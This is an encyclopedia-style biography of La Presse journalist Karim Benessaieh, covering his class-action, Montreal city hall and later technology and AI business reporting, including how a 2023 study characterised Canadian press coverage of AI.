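# Karim Benessaieh: his career and reporting at La Presse

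## General and city reporting in the print years

Karim Benessaieh covers technology, science and artificial intelligence (AI) for La Presse, a French-language daily in Montreal. La Presse was founded in 1884, has published only online since the end of 2017 and belongs to a non-profit trust. Mila, the Quebec AI institute, is also in Montreal. Its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on the neural networks that today's AI systems use.

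The confirmed articles from Benessaieh's print years cover lawsuits, property tax and who would be mayor.

La Presse stopped printing on weekdays in 2016 and on Saturdays at the end of 2017. Scanned print issues document the earlier part of Benessaieh's career, and signed online articles document the later part. The scans are in a searchable digital collection at Bibliothèque et Archives nationales du Québec (BAnQ), the province's national library and archive. His bylines show what he wrote and roughly when, but not much more, and none of the print bylines described below includes a job title. His hiring date, training and any earlier employer remain unconfirmed.

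### Class actions, 2009

Benessaieh's earliest confirmed byline appeared in La Presse on 17 February 2009, but it is probably not his first. The paper announced the feature on its front page and ran three articles under his name on pages A2 and A3, which would be a lot of space for a newcomer.

La Presse asked on its front page whether Quebec was really a paradise for class actions, lawsuits in which one person sues on behalf of a group once a judge has authorised the case. Plaintiffs across Canada had filed 106 applications in 2008, including 56 in Quebec and 24 in Ontario, which has many more people. The national figures came from the Canadian Bar Association, and La Presse had obtained the Quebec tally as an exclusive.

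Benessaieh opened with André Fortin, one of the 56 applicants. Fortin lived near Joliette and used eight to ten cans of Gillette shaving foam a year. He began to doubt that they held the 255 grams on the label, so he bought an electronic scale and concluded that the cans were about 20% short. He estimated that he had lost $35 over the years and applied for a class action in November 2008. The example is well chosen, because few people would go to court alone over $35.

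Benessaieh asked Quebec lawyers who represent citizens and others who represent companies whether the province was a paradise for class actions, and all of them said no. François Lebeau, a plaintiffs' lawyer, called the idea a myth and pointed to the "avalanches" of class actions in the United States. The lawyers attributed Quebec's lead mostly to history. The province passed its class action law in 1978, before any other in Canada, and a public fund helps pay for cases. The fund distributed more than $2 million in 2007 according to the main article, or $1.9 million according to a sidebar. The sidebars also report that judges authorised about thirty class actions in 2006, compared with some 138,000 individual civil proceedings, but that those class actions potentially affected 426,000 people.

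The unanimity carries some weight because it includes the defence side. But except for Fortin, everyone Benessaieh quoted worked with class actions professionally, as a lawyer, professor or judge. Benessaieh mentioned critics who had been complaining about Quebec for three decades, but did not name or quote any of them.

Benessaieh also reported that lawyers on both sides thought judges had become more reluctant to authorise cases. One of the two explanations he reported was haste. Since the late 1990s the first application filed had taken priority over later ones, and in 2003 Quebec made authorisation easier, so lawyers raced to file and some of their applications were poor. François Fontaine, a defence lawyer, called the rush unhealthy. Pierre-Claude Lafond, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, agreed that judges were turning down weak files, and did not think the courts had chosen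 to be stricter. One sidebar describes an apparent example of the race. In June 2008 the federal Competition Bureau alleged that gasoline retailers in four Quebec towns had conspired to fix prices, and by the next day lawyers had filed four applications.

The other explanation was that judges had added an unwritten test to the law's four criteria for authorising a case. Lebeau suspected they were also considering whether the case would be manageable. Yves Lauzon, one of the people behind the original law, preferred to call this test proportionality, and said he had noticed judges becoming stricter over the previous six months. Fontaine thought judges were reacting to the complex cases they had authorised since 2003 and now had to try.

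André Prévost, the judge in charge of class actions in Montreal, denied all of this. He said the averages for authorised cases had stayed the same over three or five years, and lawyers might be noticing more refusals because there were more applications. His answer is ambiguous. If the number of authorised cases had held steady while applications rose, the share that succeeded had fallen, and the lawyers were right about their odds even if no judge had changed the test. They were wrong if he meant that the share itself had held steady. Readers can't tell which was true from the figures printed with the feature, because the chart of authorised cases stops in 2006. Benessaieh did describe the trend as still unclear, and he gave Prévost the last word.

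The two shorter articles each covered a single case, one of them involving a Second Cup café on boulevard Saint-Laurent. The city had just finished two years of roadworks there when the gas utility, Gaz Métropolitain, announced in April 2008 that it would dig at 43 places. The café estimated its loss at 25% of revenue. Its operator applied to sue on behalf of several hundred owners, tenants and businesses along the street, but no judge had yet authorised the case. The article gives only the plaintiff's side, with no reply from the utility.

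The other was about a Supreme Court of Canada judgment of 20 November 2008, which ordered a cement company, Ciment Saint-Laurent, to pay $15 million to residents of Beauport, near Quebec City, who had lived with its dust. The company had obeyed the law, but the court held that a neighbour can still owe compensation if the nuisance goes beyond what people should normally have to tolerate. Benessaieh introduced the ruling as an earthquake, then quoted Lafond as saying that it only clarified existing law and would not spread to areas such as suits against doctors. The best support for calling it an earthquake is Benessaieh's own report that four other judgments had referred to the ruling in under three months. He also told readers that Fontaine had defended the company and that the court had cited Lafond twelve times, so they could discount both men's views accordingly.

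### City hall, 2012 and 2013

His next confirmed bylines come almost four years later, in three issues spanning just under a year. All concern Montreal politics, which is enough to establish that he was covering city hall during that time. It is less certain that city hall was his regular beat, because other La Presse reporters covered the same stories and he shared one of the bylines.

The first of these issues appeared on Friday, 2 November 2012, during a political crisis. The Charbonneau Commission, a public inquiry into corruption in Quebec's construction industry, was hearing testimony about rigged city contracts, and Mayor Gérald Tremblay faced calls to explain himself. On Tuesday, 30 October, his administration presented a budget that raised property tax by 3.3%. On Thursday he announced that he was taking a few days' rest. The next morning, La Presse (2012) ran two articles by Benessaieh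 on pages A2 and A3.

The property tax article was based mainly on a press briefing by Michael Applebaum, who chaired the city's executive committee and was Tremblay's second-in-command. Applebaum said taxpayers were frustrated by what they were seeing at the inquiry, and that he had asked the city's managers for other budget scenarios. He did not rule out dropping the increase altogether, which would have cost the city $103 million. Council was due to vote on the budget on 13 November.

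Benessaieh then asked the opposition for its reaction. Its leader, Louise Harel, welcomed the news but called it an attempt at diversion. She had sat through the finance committee's budget hearings that morning, and nobody had mentioned the idea. Richard Bergeron, leader of Projet Montréal, proposed a specific cut. He said 1.2 points of the 3.3% were for a water fund whose projects had stalled while the city waited for a new law on fraud in construction, so the city could easily drop that part.

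The article also reported that fifteen suburban mayors, led by Peter Trent of Westmount, had walked out of the budget hearings to protest the tax burden and the cost of pensions. Benessaieh added that they held only 13% of the votes on the council that Montreal shares with its suburbs, so they could not block the budget.

His other article that day, which seems the more useful of the two, explained what would happen if Tremblay resigned. Benessaieh worked from the provincial law on municipal elections and cited the two relevant sections. To avoid a by-election, Tremblay had to wait until midnight that night, when less than twelve months would remain before the general election of 3 November 2013. Jane Cowell-Poitras, a little-known councillor from Lachine whom Benessaieh could not reach, would then become acting mayor. Within 30 days the councillors would have to elect one of their own by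 secret ballot, unless they chose within 15 days to call a by-election. If the vote was tied, the council's president, Harout Chitilian, would decide. Tremblay's party, Union Montréal, would have 34 of the 64 seats, so the new mayor would very likely come from its ranks.

Tremblay resigned on Monday, 5 November, the day he had been due back at work, and the news led the front page of La Presse (2012) the next morning. CTV News' *Michael Applebaum elected mayor of Montreal* reports that a resignation a few days earlier would have meant a by-election.

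Benessaieh's political forecast, that the next mayor would come from Union Montréal, was less accurate. He and a colleague, Pierre-André Normandin, reported that Applebaum, who had left the party to run as an independent, had beaten Richard Deschamps in the council's vote by 31 to 29. Their article says the vote took place "yesterday", and the minutes, Ville de Montréal's *Séance extraordinaire du conseil municipal du vendredi 16 novembre 2012* (2012), give the date of the meeting, so the article belongs to the issue of 17 November. Others had also expected a Union Montréal mayor. According to CTV News, whoever the party backed had looked like a sure winner until Applebaum broke away. If one of Applebaum's supporters had switched sides, the count would have been 30 to 30 and the tie rule would have applied.

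Benessaieh covered Bergeron again the following autumn, when Bergeron was running for mayor. On 11 October, about three weeks before the election, La Presse (2013) printed Benessaieh's account of an editorial interview with the candidate at the newspaper. The main topic was Bergeron's promise of a 15-kilometre tram network by 2017, costing $1 billion. Bergeron, an urban planner, bristled at being called a man of one idea. He said he had worked on the plan for 14 years and was the best expert on such things in Quebec.

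He argued in part that the public had not reacted when the cost of rebuilding the Turcot highway interchange rose, by his figures, from $800 million to $3.7 billion, yet any spending on public transport made everyone nervous. He also thought the city was losing its middle class, with 22,000 people a year leaving for the suburbs. He called his three main rivals "small thinkers" who offered families only modest incentives to stay.

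Benessaieh reported that Bergeron saw three possible obstacles to the tram. The provincial government could rule that it was not the city's business, the province could block a loan of about $750 million, or residents could revolt. On the deadline, Bergeron replied that Montreal had built its first metro network in four years from 1962, and that Bordeaux had needed only four years for its tram.

Almost everything in the article is Bergeron's own account, as one would expect from an interview with a candidate. Benessaieh wrote that Bergeron was the only one convinced the tram was feasible, which is a fairly strong warning to the reader. But the article quotes no engineer, transit official or rival explaining why others were unconvinced. Bergeron is also its only source for the claim that the studies were finished and the 2017 date was realistic.

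## Technology, science and AI reporting

By October 2017, four years after the Bergeron interview, Benessaieh was writing about Google for the business pages. No confirmed article falls between the two, so the date of his move to technology reporting is uncertain, and the move may have been gradual.

The evidence for this later period comes from the reference list of *Entraîner l'actualité* (2023), which includes five of Benessaieh's articles. The study, by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, examines how Canadian newspapers covered AI from 2012 to 2021.

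| Date | Headline | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2017 | "Google confronte Amazon et Apple" (Google takes on Amazon and Apple) | Affaires |
| 11 June 2018 | "Fintech: Un nouveau fonds montréalais de 75 millions" (Fintech: a new $75 million Montreal fund) | Économie |
| 22 May 2021 | "La voiture autonome a-t-elle heurté un mur?" (Has the self-driving car hit a wall?) | Affaires |
| 1 November 2021 | "Intelligence artificielle: Passer au concret grâce à une norme ISO" (AI: getting practical with an ISO standard) | Techno |
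| 9 March 2022 | "Intelligence artificielle: Le Québec se classe 7e au monde" (AI: Quebec ranks seventh in the world) | Techno |

Only the last two articles have AI in the headline, though self-driving cars also depend on it. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes technical standards for industry. It is unconfirmed whom Benessaieh quoted, how he explained the technology, and whether he included critics' views.

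The two Techno articles are the best evidence that technology had become a regular subject for Benessaieh by the winter of 2021–22, since a general business reporter could have written the other three. In 2015 a colleague, Jean-François Codère, wrote in the same business pages about Google moving in on its rivals. This is very weak evidence that Benessaieh started covering technology later, because several reporters may have covered Google at once.

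All five articles count as business coverage. Affaires is the business section of La Presse+, the paper's tablet edition, and the two Techno articles also have web addresses under business. None of the five appeared in a science section, so there is no dated example of his science reporting.

It is harder to say how much of his work was about AI, because Dandurand and colleagues were studying AI coverage and had little reason to cite his articles on other subjects. Others at La Presse also wrote about AI. Jean-Sébastien Gagnon wrote in 2018 about the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, and the columnist Jean-Philippe Décarie wrote about the local AI industry twice in early 2022, the second time a week before Benessaieh's article on Quebec's ranking.

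### AI in the business pages

Dandurand and colleagues found that business pages carried nearly 45% of the AI coverage in the French-language newspapers in their sample. One of the 14 journalists they interviewed said that technology was covered largely from a business angle. Of the articles they analysed, 2,526 covered business, the economy and the financing of AI, and 2,010 covered possible applications.

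The researchers saw this as a problem because they thought business sections were often poorly equipped to investigate AI's social effects, such as exclusion and inequality. They also found that reporters relied heavily on computer scientists, who had an interest in the success of their research, and that coverage included far too few critical voices.

According to the researchers, early articles described AI only briefly, often by what it was going to achieve, partly because reporters had little time or space and had to hold the attention of readers with no technical background. From 2017 to 2020, coverage intensified and tended to confuse future promises with current achievements, although it also raised ethical questions more often. In 2020 and 2021, more articles covered technical failures and ethical problems, but the researchers thought these did little to change the prevailing story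 that AI was inevitable or good for the Canadian economy.

Benessaieh's headlines fit this account fairly well. Those about a new investment fund and a world ranking for Quebec are typical of the economic news the researchers describe, while the May 2021 question about self-driving cars seems closer to the more sceptical reporting of that time. But editors often write headlines, and five are too few to judge a reporter by. The criticisms concern the Canadian press as a whole, and some may not apply to his articles.

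### Bengio, Mila and the years after 2022

There is no confirmed article by Benessaieh about Bengio or Mila, although La Presse has written about Bengio. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio* (2019) links to an article naming him the paper's personality of the week in June 2019, and Bengio's website lists a La Presse article of 18 July 2020 on using AI against the coronavirus. Neither listing names a reporter, so neither article can be credited to Benessaieh.

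His last confirmed technology article is from March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Any AI reporting he has done since then is unconfirmed, as is his current job title. No confirmed interview or signed commentary gives his own opinion of AI or its risks.
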